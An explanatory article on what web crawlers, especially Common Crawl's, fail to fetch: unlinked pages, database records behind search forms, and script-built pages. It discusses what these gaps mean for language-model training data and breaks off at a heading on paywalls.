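# What web crawlers miss, and what the missing content implies for language-model training data

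## How does text on the web become training data?

A web crawler is a program that fetches web pages, reads the links in them and fetches the pages those links lead to. Search engines have long used crawlers to build their indexes, and developers of large language models now depend on them too. A model first learns from a very large body of text, called its pretraining corpus, and most of that text comes from crawls. No crawler reaches every page, and which text is missing, and whether that makes a model worse, depends a good deal on how crawlers find pages and what happens to the pages afterwards.

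### Surface, deep and dark web

The usual terms for what crawlers miss come from search. The surface web is the set of pages that a general search engine's crawler can reach and index. The deep web, a term Michael Bergman coined in 2001, is all the web content that such crawlers do not index. Most of it is mundane, such as webmail, online banking, members-only forums, paywalled articles, and catalogue records that appear only after someone types in a query. The dark web is the small part of the deep web that a reader can open only with special software such as Tor, a network that hides where its users and servers are.

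Most of the material that crawlers miss is not criminal. Journalists often give the opposite impression by writing "deep web" when they mean the dark web, a mix-up that dates from about 2009 and spread with the coverage of Silk Road, a drug market on Tor. In December 2020 Tor had an estimated 76,300 active sites, of which perhaps 18,000 held original content. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 41.2 million hosts (web server names, each of which may hold many pages) for a single monthly crawl of the open web, so adding every Tor site would hardly change the count.

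### The crawl loop

Google, in its guide for site owners, explains that the web has no central registry of pages. A crawler therefore has to discover them, mostly by following links. Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, sets out the steps as the open-source crawler Apache Nutch runs them:

1. The operator loads some starting addresses, the seeds, into a database.
2. The crawler selects addresses from the database and puts them in a queue, the fetch list.
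3. It checks each host's robots.txt file and skips the addresses that the file closes to it.
4. It requests the remaining pages and stores what the servers return.
5. It extracts the links from those pages.
6. It adds the new addresses to the database and goes back to step 2.

Robots.txt is a plain text file at the top level of a site, in which the owner lists what crawlers may fetch. Martijn Koster devised the scheme in 1994, and *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) specifies it as an internet standard. The file consists of groups of rules, each headed by the name of one or more crawlers. A crawler follows the group that names it or, if none does, the group marked with an asterisk. Common Crawl's own file is very short and lets any crawler fetch anything except the site's search results. In the version of its file that Nagel showed, the German newspaper *Die Zeit* blocked the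 crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu entirely, let Apple's crawler in almost everywhere, and closed a list of folders to crawlers it did not name.

These rules are requests. Koster and colleagues state that they "are not a form of access authorization", and a crawler that ignores them may well get the page anyway. If a site has no robots.txt file, crawlers may fetch everything, but if the server returns an internal error when asked for the file, a compliant crawler must treat the whole site as closed. A badly configured server can therefore take a site out of a crawl without the owner intending it.

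An invented example shows how pages can be left out of training data. A harbour museum's site has six pages, and its robots.txt file disallows the members' folder for all crawlers. A crawler starts with the home page as its only seed.

| Page | How a visitor reaches it | What happens in the crawl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home page | Directly | Fetched as the seed |
| Opening hours | Link on the home page | Fetched in the next round |
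| History of the harbour | Link on the home page | Fetched in the next round |
| Members' newsletter | Link on the home page | Missed: robots.txt closes its folder |
| Memoir of a flood | Link in the newsletter, nowhere else | Missed: its address never enters the queue |
| Record of a fishing boat | Search form on the home page | Missed: the server builds the page only after a query |

The museum keeps the memoir in an open folder, but the only link to it is on a page that the crawler may not read. Nagel lists this among the consequences of respecting robots.txt, since the crawler can't see links in disallowed content. A sitemap, a file in which a site lists its own addresses, would have put the memoir in the crawler's queue. It might also have added the boat record, if that record has a fixed address.

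Common Crawl's engineers add links to its database between main crawls rather than during them, as Nagel described the process in 2023. They add about 4 billion links sampled from the previous crawl, about 4 billion addresses sampled from sitemaps, and some 1.5 billion new links from a quick, shallow crawl that starts from 40 million home pages. The crawler waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host to avoid overloading it, so a two-week crawl can take at most about 240,000 pages from any one host.

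### Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that crawls the open web roughly once a month and gives the results away. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, after leaving Google, and still chairs the board. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, the Elbaz family's foundation is the main funder and the staff numbers about 18. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, traces the project to Elbaz's worry that Google, with all its data, could become a "monopoly of innovation". According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), the plan was to mimic the way Google crawled the web, so that researchers and small firms could have similar data. Common Crawl was not created for AI training, and for most of its history its users were mainly researchers from various fields.

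*Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, by three Common Crawl engineers (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), gives the size of a crawl as 2 to 3 billion addresses. The crawl of 6 to 19 November 2026 holds 2.20 billion pages, about 35% of which (767.9 million) come from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. In 2023, according to Nagel's figures, Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, retrieved 3 billion pages from a list of 4 billion addresses. The causes of failure included error responses, robots.txt refusals, network trouble and breakdowns among the cheap rented machines used for fetching.

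Common Crawl's archive is a sample of the web that generally does not include all of any website, according to the organisation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. People often call the archive a copy of the internet, and the same page uses that phrase to describe the organisation's mission. Even a small site can be missing many pages. Search Engine Journal reported that a site owner compared a sitemap of 97 pages with the July 2026 crawl and found only 42 of them, and that one article had appeared in just 1 of the last 12 crawls. A single crawl understates what the archive holds because CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, returns less and less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026), so a page missing from one crawl may be in another.

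Other organisations have made training corpora from Common Crawl's archive. Google produced C4 in 2019 from one monthly snapshot and trained its T5 models on it. C4 therefore lacks pages that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, didn't fetch that month, even if it fetched them in every other month. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released RefinedWeb in 2023 for its Falcon models, and the AI company Hugging Face released FineWeb in 2024. According to a Mozilla count that Common Crawl cites, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on some filtered version of Common Crawl.

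### Why Google's index is a poor guide

Search engine crawlers and training-data crawlers work in much the same way but collect different pages, partly because a site can admit Googlebot and refuse Common Crawl's CCBot by name. Burns (2026) writes in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* that the delivery networks and firewalls in front of many sites now block AI crawlers by default, so a page may rank well in Google even though CCBot can't fetch it. Google also opens each page in a recent version of Chrome and runs its scripts, which loads text missing from the server's first response. CCBot runs no scripts, according to Relevant Audience's *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit*, a marketing site's summary of Common Crawl's guide.

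Common Crawl's archive can include pages that Google crawled but did not index, and those pages can end up in a training corpus. Google gives low-quality content as one reason for leaving a page out of its index. Common Crawl ranks whole domains by how closely other domains link to them and tries to avoid spam, but its staff do not judge the content of individual pages.

Burns works for Common Crawl and wrote the post for site owners, who the organisation hopes will allow its crawler, CCBot. The post's slogan, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model", is an overstatement. Baack points out that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. A site that blocks CCBot may still allow those.

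### From page to corpus

Suppose that CCBot has fetched the museum's page on the history of the harbour. It saves the server's response in a WARC file, the standard format for web archives. It doesn't save the page's images or style sheets, and it cuts off anything beyond 5 MiB (1 MiB until March 2025). Common Crawl then extracts the text and publishes it separately in WET files. For November 2026, these take up 6.03 TiB compressed, against 87.78 TiB for the WARC files. The text still includes the site's menus, headers and footers, which anyone building a corpus has to remove. This step is called extraction when the builder starts from the raw page.

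Common Crawl deliberately leaves the next step, filtering, to others. The order and strictness of the filters vary between corpora, but Baack describes a fairly standard set. A language identifier labels each page, and the most popular corpora keep only English. Builders then cut the text down with simple rules. Some drop every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, or every page that contains a word from a blocklist.

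Many builders also use a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages by how closely they resemble a reference set. For Pile-CC, a corpus from the research group EleutherAI, the reference set was the text of pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. The group set the passing score to get the amount of text it wanted. "Quality" here means similarity to pages that some Reddit users linked to, so a well-written page in an unfamiliar style can fail.

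Deduplication removes repeated pages and passages. If the local newspaper reprinted the museum's history, only one copy may survive, and not necessarily the museum's. Finally, the developers mix the crawled text with hand-picked sources, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers from the preprint server arXiv, and books from Project Gutenberg.

The history page could well get through all these steps, because it is several paragraphs of ordinary English prose. The museum's other two fetched pages probably would not, because neither the home page, which consists of a menu and a slogan, nor the table of opening hours has a line ending in a full stop. Of the six pages online, three are in the archive, and probably only one would reach the corpus.

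### Three kinds of absence

Some knowledge was never online. For example, the museum might have a retired pilot's account of the harbour's sandbanks on a cassette in its storeroom, which no crawler could collect. Other text, such as the newsletter, the memoir and the boat record, was online, but the crawler didn't fetch it. The crawler did fetch the home page and the opening hours, but a corpus builder then discarded them.

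Only text that a filter discarded is easy to recover, because the raw pages remain in the archive and a builder can include them by using a different filter. As Paris and colleagues put it, "if a URL is never fetched, no downstream filter can recover it". This point is slightly weaker for text than for URLs, since the flood memoir might also reach the corpus through a book or another site. Otherwise, someone has to change what the crawler can reach, with a link, a sitemap or a new rule in robots.txt, and then wait for a later crawl. For the pilot's account, someone must first transcribe and publish it.

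Some kinds of missing content are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can count discarded text directly by comparing a corpus with the crawl it came from, but they have to estimate the number of unfetched pages. Common Crawl suggests either checking a site's pages against its sitemap, where the sitemap is accurate, or inferring the unseen share statistically from how much successive crawls overlap, though neither method can detect the cassette.

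## Why do unlinked pages and pages behind search forms stay unseen?

The crawler missed the flood memoir on the museum's site because the only link to it was on a page closed to crawlers. Other pages have no incoming links at all. This is often true of pages for database records, because the server builds each page only after a visitor fills in a form.

### How far links lead

*Graph structure in the web* (Broder, Kumar and colleagues, 2000) presented the best-known map of the web's links. It used a May 1999 crawl by AltaVista, then a major search engine, that covered about 203 million pages and 1.47 billion links. A crawler can follow a link only from the page that contains it to the page it names, so Broder and colleagues worked out which pages could reach which others in that direction. Researchers call the result the bow tie, and its knot is a core of pages that can all reach one another.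 *Graph Structure in the Web — Revisited* (Meusel, Vigna and colleagues, 2014) repeated the analysis on 3.5 billion pages that Common Crawl gathered in the first half of 2012.

| Part | How its pages connect | Share in AltaVista's 1999 crawl | Share in Common Crawl's 2012 crawl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core | Every page can reach every other | 27.7% | 51.3% |
| IN | Lead to the core, but the core does not lead back | 21.3% | 32.0% |
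| OUT | The core leads to them, but they do not lead back | 21.2% | 6.0% |
| Tendrils and tubes | Attached to IN or OUT, with no path to or from the core | 21.5% | 4.9% |
| Disconnected | No links to or from the other parts | 8.2% | 5.8% |

IN might include new sites that nobody has linked to yet, and OUT includes company sites that link only to their own pages.

Broder and colleagues also effectively simulated a crawl from each of 570 randomly chosen pages. Each run either died out, usually after fewer than 90 pages, or grew to about 100 million. All 264 runs that started in the core or in IN grew to the larger size. Runs from OUT reached about 3,100 pages on average, and runs from the tendrils or the disconnected part reached about 20.

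The choice of seeds therefore matters more than their number. A crawler that starts anywhere in the core can find the core and OUT, which in 1999 came to 99.6 million pages, or 49% of AltaVista's total. Adding a million more seeds in the core would not help it find any more pages. To reach a page in IN, the crawler has to start from that page or from another that leads to it.

AltaVista found its IN pages only because it had built up a large set of starting points over the years, some sent in by site owners. The table leaves out any page that nobody had linked to or submitted, so these percentages don't measure the share of the web that link-following misses.

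The percentages also depend on who did the crawling. Meusel and colleagues found very different proportions from Broder and colleagues, and concluded that the bow tie's shape mostly reflects the crawling process. In the 2012 crawl, 20% of the pages had no incoming link from any other page in it, probably because Common Crawl had used so many seeds (at least 71 million, by their estimate). Broder and colleagues had thought their results fairly insensitive to the choice of crawl because a second one, from October 1999, gave much the same picture, but AltaVista ran both. The large core does seem to be a real feature of the web, and the web has become better connected. A path of links led from one randomly chosen page to another about 24% of the time in 1999 and 48% in 2012.

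Common Crawl's history shows how much the starting list matters. In 2016, a user asked why the archive lacked a "Mission and Values" page that had a plain link from another page on the same site. Nagel (2016) replied in *how complete is CommonCrawl?* that the crawler did not follow links directly at the time, to avoid collecting too many duplicates and too much spam. Instead, it chose pages each month from a database of more than 7 billion addresses, mostly donated by the search engine Blekko and the marketing firm Moz. By March 2019, Common Crawl was looking for new addresses itself through news feeds, sitemaps and shallow side crawls.

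Site owners can mark a link "nofollow", usually to avoid boosting the target's rank in search engines, and Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, does not follow links marked this way. If all the links to a page are nofollow, CCBot won't find it unless a sitemap or some other source supplies the address.

### Why a search form stops a crawler

Many search forms use a method called GET, in which the browser adds the visitor's choices to the end of the address. A list of trawlers from one port, for example, then has its own address, which anyone could bookmark or link to. Until someone links to that address, a crawler would have to fill in the form to find it, and one that only follows links will miss it.

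Suppose the museum's database holds 1,800 boats and its form has five menus. The first four include the choice "any", and each results page lists every matching boat.

| Menu | Choices | Possible submissions so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home port | 25 | 25 |
| Type of boat | 12 | 300 |
| Decade built | 16 | 4,800 |
| Hull material | 5 | 24,000 |
| Sort order | 4 | 96,000 |

A crawler that tried every combination of menu options would make 53 submissions for every boat in the database. At one request every five seconds, that would take five and a half days, and most of the pages would be empty or would repeat boats from other pages. The crawler could list every boat with only 24 submissions by picking each port in turn and leaving the other menus unchanged, but a program has no advance information about which menu to use.

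Commercial sites have the same problem on a much larger scale. *Google's Deep-Web Crawl* (Madhavan, Ko and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of cars.com, a car sales site. Its search form had five inputs and more than 240 million possible submissions, but the site listed only about 650,000 cars. Text boxes are even harder for a crawler, because they have no list of choices to try.

### HiWE: filling in forms by topic

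Sriram Raghavan and Hector Garcia-Molina of Stanford University built an early crawler for such forms, which they described in *Crawling the Hidden Web* (2001). They called it HiWE, for Hidden Web Exposer. It collects material on one topic at a time, and a person has to prepare it by supplying lists of likely values under labels, for example a list of chip makers under "company". Each value has a weight between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the label. HiWE then deals with a form as follows:

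1. It separates the form into its inputs and finds the label of each one, by estimating which piece of text a browser would display nearest to it.
2. It notes which values each input allows. A menu has a fixed list, while a text box takes anything.
3. It compares the label of each text box with the labels of its own lists, allowing for small differences in wording. If one is close enough, it uses the values in that list.
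4. It combines values for the different inputs, scores each combination from the weights, and submits those above a minimum score.
5. It checks whether the response is a page of results or an error message, and stores the results.

HiWE can also add to its lists as it crawls. If one site has a menu of company names, HiWE can enter those names into a text box on another site.

Raghavan and Garcia-Molina tested HiWE on news and reports about the semiconductor industry from 50 sites. The success rate depended heavily on how combinations of values were scored. When a combination scored only as high as its least certain value, 2,853 of HiWE's 3,214 submissions (89%) returned results. Under a more generous rule, which treated the weights as probabilities, HiWE made 4,316 submissions, but only 2,810 (65%) returned results.

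These figures measure how rarely HiWE wasted a request, not the share of each database it retrieved, which is what matters for coverage. *Harnessing the Deep Web* (Madhavan, Afanasiev and colleagues, 2009) points out that HiWE also treated the inputs as independent. On a car site, for example, it could pair a make with another maker's model.

### Google submits forms in advance

Preparing lists by hand is reasonable for one topic but not for the whole web. Madhavan and colleagues estimated that there were tens of millions of potentially useful forms or more, and the lists would have to cover over 100 languages. Google's engineers therefore tried to handle forms with very little understanding of what they were about.

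Surfacing is an approach in which the system chooses submissions for each search form ahead of time, fetches the resulting pages and adds them to the search index. The main alternative was virtual integration, in which a search engine passes a user's query to suitable forms when the user searches. That works for specialised services such as flight booking, but it doesn't build a store of pages, so it would be of little use for a training corpus.

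For a text box that takes any keyword, the system first submits words characteristic of the site's already indexed pages. It then picks new words from the results, submits those, and repeats the process. From all the words it has tried, it keeps a set that brings back varied pages. On the museum's site, it might start with "trawler" and "harbour" and pick up the names of boatyards from the first results.

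Some text boxes accept only a particular type of value, such as a postal code, a date or a price. Madhavan and colleagues found common types like these in as many as 6.7% of English-language forms in the United States. If the system detects that a box takes postal codes, it can supply them without determining whether the form finds shops or used cars.

For forms with several inputs, *Google's Deep-Web Crawl* describes a test of which ones are worth varying. The system first varies one input at a time and leaves the rest at their defaults. It computes a signature for each resulting page, a short code based on the page's text that ignores layout and word order. If too few of the signatures differ, the system rejects that input. On the museum's form, the four sort orders would all produce the same signature because they list the same 1,800 boats, but different ports would produce different signatures.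 The system then adds a second input to each one that passed, tests the pairs, and tests larger combinations only where smaller ones have passed.

This test can still go wrong when two inputs belong together. Madhavan and colleagues describe a car-search form with a minimum and a maximum price, each with 10 values. Varying them separately and then together could produce 120 addresses (10 + 10 + 100), many with a minimum above the maximum. A system that recognised the pair could cover the same cars with 10 addresses, one for each price band. About 20% of English-language forms in the United States seemed to contain such pairs.

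According to Google's *Crawling through HTML forms* (2008), Google submitted forms on only a small number of particularly useful sites and made very few fetches from each. The crawler obeyed robots.txt and avoided forms that asked for passwords or personal details. A few pages could be enough to start with, because the ordinary crawler could follow links from them to more of the database. Madhavan and colleagues report that the number of addresses their method generated grew with the size of the database rather than the number of possible queries.

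By 2009, surfaced pages were appearing in the results of more than 1,000 Google searches per second. They covered hundreds of subject areas and over 45 languages. The 10,000 forms that affected the most searches supplied only half of the surfaced results that users saw, and the top 100,000 supplied 85%.

Madhavan and colleagues explain this spread by noting that surfacing made more difference for rare queries than for popular ones. The surface web already had plenty of pages about celebrities and popular products, and the businesses behind them had paid specialists to make their sites easy to crawl. Their main examples for rare queries are portals of regulations and survey results run by governments and non-governmental organisations, which can't afford such specialists. If that pattern still holds, a crawler that ignores forms loses more public records and specialist information than popular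 content. However, this evidence comes from search traffic, and nobody counted the missing text.

### What surfacing leaves out

Google's system did not submit forms that use the POST method. A POST form sends the visitor's choices inside the request instead of in the address, so all its results share one address and a search engine can't link to a particular result. Sites mostly use POST for actions that change something on the server, such as buying a ticket, which a crawler should not do. But some sites also use it for plain searches, and the system missed their records.

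The crawler also missed any record that its chosen queries didn't bring up. Madhavan and colleagues say that light crawling extracted large portions of the databases they worked on, which may well be true, but that doesn't guarantee similar coverage of the millions of others. They also say that nobody had a satisfactory method for stating, with a given confidence, what share of a site's content a crawler had exposed.

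Surfacing also loses the structure of the records it reaches. A database stores "Ford Focus" in a field for the car's model, but on a results page it is just a phrase. Madhavan and colleagues imagine a user searching for a used 1993 Ford Focus and getting a page of Honda Civics, because one seller had written that a 1993 Civic "has better mileage than the Ford Focus". A language model trained on such a page would also get the text without the database fields.

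### Do training-data crawlers submit forms?

CCBot almost certainly doesn't submit search forms. Common Crawl's documentation describes following links and reading sitemaps but doesn't mention submitting forms. CCBot runs on Common Crawl's own version of Apache Nutch, and under Apache Nutch's standard settings, the crawler ignores the address a form sends its data to. An operator can change that setting, but the crawler would then risk submitting empty forms, and it still wouldn't be choosing useful queries. In a 2017 mailing-list thread titled *common crawl dataset*, a user asked for a list of pages with search boxes, and Nagel questioned whether there was any universal way to detect them.

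There seems to be no public description of any other training-data crawler that submits search forms either. AI companies publish little about how their crawlers work, so some may submit forms without disclosing it. Corpora made from Common Crawl can include a database record only if the crawler found the record's address without submitting a form.

### Sitemaps and ordinary links

A site owner can supply that address in a sitemap. Google introduced sitemaps as an experiment in 2005 (blog post, *Using an XML Sitemap to Index Fresh Content Quicker*), and other major search engines later supported them. In *Sitemaps*, Schonfeld and Shivakumar (2009) compared using sitemaps with following links, both on several large websites and on billions of addresses known to Google, and concluded that the two methods complement each other well. A sitemap may be the only practical way for a crawler to find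 a record with no incoming links, short of submitting the form.

Sitemaps only partly solve this problem for Common Crawl. In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, Behrendt (2022) asked how complete the crawl was. Nagel replied that sitemaps supplied addresses from about 12 million domains, while the crawl covered more than 30 million. He said Common Crawl could not rely on sitemaps alone because many sites have none and others don't keep theirs up to date. Common Crawl also looks for sitemaps listed in a site's robots.txt file, so a sitemap submitted only to Google may not help, and even a page listed in a sitemap that Common Crawl finds is not guaranteed to be fetched.

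Ordinary links have probably done at least as much to expose pages behind search forms. Even in 2009, according to Madhavan and colleagues, many of these results pages also had plain links, so crawlers could reach them without special methods. Online shops have a strong reason to provide such links because they want search engines to find every product. A small archive or a government registry may lack both the money and the motive. Nobody appears to have measured what share of database records now has an ordinary link or a sitemap entry, so it is unclear how much text search forms still keep out of training data.

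The museum, at least, could easily solve its problem by adding a page that lists its 24 ports, with links from each port to its boats and from each boat to its record. A crawler could then reach all 1,800 records without submitting the form.

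## What does a crawler miss when scripts build the page?

A page that is open to crawlers and has plenty of incoming links can still be almost empty in the archive if scripts supply its text. Scripts are programs, almost always written in JavaScript, that the visitor's browser runs after the page arrives.

### What the server sends

Suppose the harbour museum adds a page about shipwrecks and builds it this way. The server's response might look like this:

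```html
<html>
  <head><title>Wrecks - Harbour Museum</title></head>
  <body>
    <div id="wrecks">Loading...</div>
    <script src="/js/wrecks.js"></script>
  </body>
</html>
```

A browser downloads the file wrecks.js and runs it. The script then requests the museum's wreck stories from the server and puts them where "Loading..." was, so the visitor reads something like this:

> The schooner *Marta* struck the north sandbank on 3 November 1911. The pilot boat rescued all nine of her crew, and her timber washed ashore for weeks.

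When scripts build a page, a crawler that doesn't run them may get only the title and the word "Loading...". Google's *Understand the JavaScript SEO basics* uses the term "app shell" for pages whose first response lacks the actual content.

CCBot fetched the page successfully but not the story of the *Marta*, so Common Crawl's archive would contain only the shell. The archive also leaves out script files, images and style sheets, as Nagel told a user in the mailing-list thread *commoncrawl vs archive.org etc* (2019), so a corpus builder can't run the museum's script later to recover the story.

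Some of the missing text, such as adverts, is no loss. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a study of text planted on web pages, found only empty placeholders in Common Crawl's data where scripts would have loaded adverts. A crawler that runs no scripts can even get more text than a visitor sees. Some news sites send the whole article and use a script to hide it from non-subscribers, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*.

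A site can use scripts heavily without hiding its text from crawlers. Many sites run the same code on their own server first and send the finished HTML. Google recommends this, partly because some crawlers can't run JavaScript.

### Links that appear only after a click

A script can also hide links, and with them hundreds of ordinary pages. Say the museum has published 240 news items, each on its own page of plain HTML. Its news page lists the ten newest, and a script adds ten more whenever the visitor reaches the bottom, a design called infinite scrolling. The news page's HTML contains links to only ten items. A crawler won't find the other 230 unless other pages link to them or a sitemap lists them. A "load more" button causes the same problem.

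Even a crawler that runs scripts must also scroll or click to reach content that loads only after those actions. Googlebot does neither, according to Google's *Fix lazy-loaded content*. Google says Googlebot follows ordinary HTML links but generally doesn't click buttons. The company advises sites that load items in batches to give each batch its own address, such as one ending in "?page=2", and to link the batches in sequence.

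Any crawler gets the text of every tab on a page if the HTML already includes it and a script only hides all but one tab. But if the script requests a tab's text only after a click, CCBot and Googlebot both miss it. Some sites also identify their sections by the part of the URL after a hash sign, as in "/museum#/wrecks". Browsers don't send that part to the server, so a plain crawler gets the same response for every section, and Googlebot can't reliably tell the sections apart either.

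### The cost of running scripts

To collect text that scripts generate, a crawler has to render the page, which means running the scripts as a browser would. Crawlers usually do this with a headless browser, an ordinary browser that runs without a window.

Googlebot processes script-built pages in two passes. It first reads the server's response and queues the links it finds there. Pages that return successfully then go into a second queue, unless the site has asked Google not to index them. When Google has capacity, a headless version of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, runs the scripts. Google indexes the result and checks it for further links. If the site's robots.txt blocks Googlebot from a script file, Google won't run that script and will miss any text the script would have added.

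Google has indexed script-made text since at least 2014. WS-DL's *Google and JavaScript* (2014) describes a test page whose script replaced one unique string with another, and Google's results showed only the replacement. Google can take much longer to follow links that scripts create, because Googlebot doesn't find them until the second pass. In an experiment described in *Google Needs 9× More Time To Crawl JS Than HTML* (Bućko, 2022), Google took 313 hours to reach the seventh page in a chain of such links, compared with 36 hours for plain HTML links. The delay may be shorter for popular sites.

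*Sprinter* (Goel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared two crawlers on 10,000 pages from 100 sites, using the same 16-core server. Headless Chrome, which runs scripts, crawled only 12% as many pages per second as a crawler that ran none. The network connection limited the plain crawler, while Chrome used all the processor time, about half of it on JavaScript.

Even with scripts switched off, Chrome processed only 17 pages per second on one server. At that rate, the 2.20 billion pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl would take 107 such servers two weeks, and running the scripts would require more servers. A large AI company could easily afford that, but it would be a serious expense for Common Crawl. Rendering also means more requests to each site. If every page needed three extra requests for its data, CCBot's limit of about 240,000 pages per host in a two-week crawl would fall to about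 60,000.

Goel and colleagues built Sprinter, a crawler that runs a site's scripts on a few pages, records which files they request, and reuses that record on other pages with the same scripts. It crawled 50,000 pages five times as fast as ordinary browser-based crawling. It saves the files a page needs but not the finished text, which a corpus builder would still have to assemble.

Web archives have a stronger reason to render pages, because they want to preserve them as visitors saw them. Browsertrix, an archiving crawler from the developer Webrecorder, loads pages in Chromium. But even archives limit how much they render. The archive described in *Web Archiving in the JavaScript Age* (2014) rendered sites' home pages but not all of the billions of addresses in its crawls.

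OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't seem to have said publicly whether their training-data crawlers run scripts. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 report by the hosting company Vercel that most AI crawlers didn't run scripts, but the companies may have changed their crawlers since then. Google already renders pages for search, though its guide doesn't mention training data.

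### What AI services read when they answer a question

Chen and colleagues tested a different kind of fetch, the kind an AI service makes when a user asks about a particular page. They built small test pages with five secret codes on each and asked the services to quote them. The first code was always in a plain paragraph, to confirm that the service had read the page. The other four were in one of these places:

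| Location of the other four codes | Does a browser display them? | Are they legible in the HTML? | Did the services return them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain paragraphs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A data block that a script copies onto the page | Yes | Yes | No |
| JSON-LD, a block that describes the page for other software | No | Yes | No |
| Scrambled, in a script within the page | Yes | No | No |
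| Scrambled, in a separate script file | Yes | No | No |

Chen and colleagues tested the services that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer to software developers. They ran the tests three times in autumn 2026, with new pages each time, and all three services gave the same results. None requested the separate script file. The researchers left out Google's tool because it was too unreliable on the test sites, and they did not run a script test on consumer apps such as ChatGPT.

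The result for data blocks is the most useful to corpus builders because those codes were legible in the HTML. Chen and colleagues infer that the services delete everything inside script tags before the model receives the page, as programs that convert HTML to text commonly do. Corpus builders use similar programs, so text in a data block may be in Common Crawl's archive and disappear only at extraction. If so, a builder could recover it by reading those blocks too. About 40% of the popular home pages that Chen and colleagues checked contained JSON-LD, although it often repeats text found elsewhere on the page.

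These tests are weak evidence about training crawlers. A service answering a question has a reason to skip slow rendering, because a user is waiting. That reason doesn't apply to a crawler collecting pages for later.

### Successful fetches with no content

A crawler can't tell from the server's status code that it has saved an empty shell. The code 200 means that the request succeeded, and servers send it with a page containing only "Loading..." as well as with a full article. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how often 200 responses lack the page's main content, using 7,293 pages fetched in October 2026. About two-thirds were sources cited in ExpertQA, a collection of experts' questions with referenced answers, and most of the rest came from sites of varying popularity.

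Zhang fetched each page with a plain request and again in headless Chromium. A language model then sorted the plain responses with status 200 into types, such as content, empty shell, block page or consent notice. Where both fetches returned content, Zhang counted the plain version as unusable if it contained less than half of the sentences and numbers in the Chromium version. When Zhang requested random addresses that did not exist, 13.1% of the sites that replied returned status 200.

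Of the real pages, 60.2% returned status 200 to the plain request, and 20.9% of those responses were unusable. The unusable share was 26.3% for the 10,000 most popular sites and 9.8% for pages that site owners had listed for AI systems in a file called llms.txt. Zhang's counts imply that about 7% of the real pages with status 200 were empty shells and nearly another 2% had lost more than half their content. Of all 4,560 responses with status 200, including those for made-up addresses, 242 were block pages or bot checks and only 21 were consent notices.

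The language model's labels were somewhat too strict. When a second model reviewed 300 sampled responses, the estimate for the part of the data they came from fell from 25.5% to 20.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 28%. In a human check of 60 of these responses, 57 could be decided, and 47 of those matched the second model's labels. "About a fifth" is therefore reasonable for this sample, which does not represent the whole web. Both of Zhang's programs also identified themselves as desktop Chrome, so sites may block CCBot, which gives its own name, at a different rate. The figure for shells probably applies better to CCBot, because a site that builds its pages with scripts usually sends every visitor the same shell.

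Rendering every page would not fix all of these failures. Rendering recovered the main content for 75% of the shells, but it failed on 6.5% of the pages whose plain version was fine, sometimes because the site blocked the headless browser. It also took a median of 19.7 seconds per page, compared with 1.6 for a plain fetch.

Zhang's simulation suggests that a crawler can use less computation by rendering a page only if the plain response looks suspicious. The main warning signs were fewer than 930 characters of text, a redirect to the home page, and a close resemblance to the site's response for a made-up address. This method rendered about 20% of the pages and produced usable content for 81.4% of all pages, compared with 80.3% when every page was rendered and 74.3% when none was.

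### How much text depends on scripts?

When both of Zhang's fetches returned content, running the scripts usually added very little. The plain version of the median page contained 98.5% of the page's sentences and numbers, but 17.3% of pages lost more than a tenth of theirs, and 2.3% lost more than half.

Older figures can look much more alarming because they measure more than missing text. *Web Archiving in the JavaScript Age* reported that over 95% of archived pages used the script tag by about 2010, and treated all of them as requiring JavaScript. But a page can use scripts for adverts, menus and visitor statistics and still have all its text in the HTML. Goel and colleagues found in 2024 that a plain crawler missed 32% of the bytes on the median page, but those bytes include images and program code, which a text corpus doesn't need. Web archives do need those files, and according to Zhang,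 most earlier research on script dependence, including Brunelle and colleagues' *The Impact of JavaScript on Archivability* (2016), was about archives.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that 58% of Common Crawl's 194.9 billion page captures yielded at least 500 characters of text. Most empty shells, the pages whose text appears only after scripts run, must be among the other 42%. That figure is a very loose upper limit on their share, because it also includes every page that is simply short, such as one listing a museum's opening hours.

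Nobody seems to have measured which kinds of site lose the most main text. The closest comparison is *the influence of javascript frameworks on web crawling*, for which Babbar, a company that runs its own crawler, fetched 50,000 addresses with and without running scripts and compared the size of the code rather than the text. Very few pages differed greatly, and those that did often used Shopify, a system for online shops, or React, a toolkit for building interactive pages. Where the difference was smaller, the extra code came mainly from cookie notices.

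*Web Price Extraction* (Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo, 2026) also describes online shops that load prices, availability and recommendations by script, and Babbar also lists customer reviews. Zhang's shells included product lists showing only "Loading..." and sports pages without scores. If these examples are typical, crawlers that don't run scripts lose more shopping and sports data than articles or reference works. Prices and live scores would be out of date by the time anyone trained a model on them, so losing the customer reviews probably matters more.

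## What lies behind logins and paywalls, and do AI developers get it another way?

Whether a paywall keeps text out of a crawl depends on where the site enforces it, on its server or in the reader's browser.

### Hard paywalls and script paywalls

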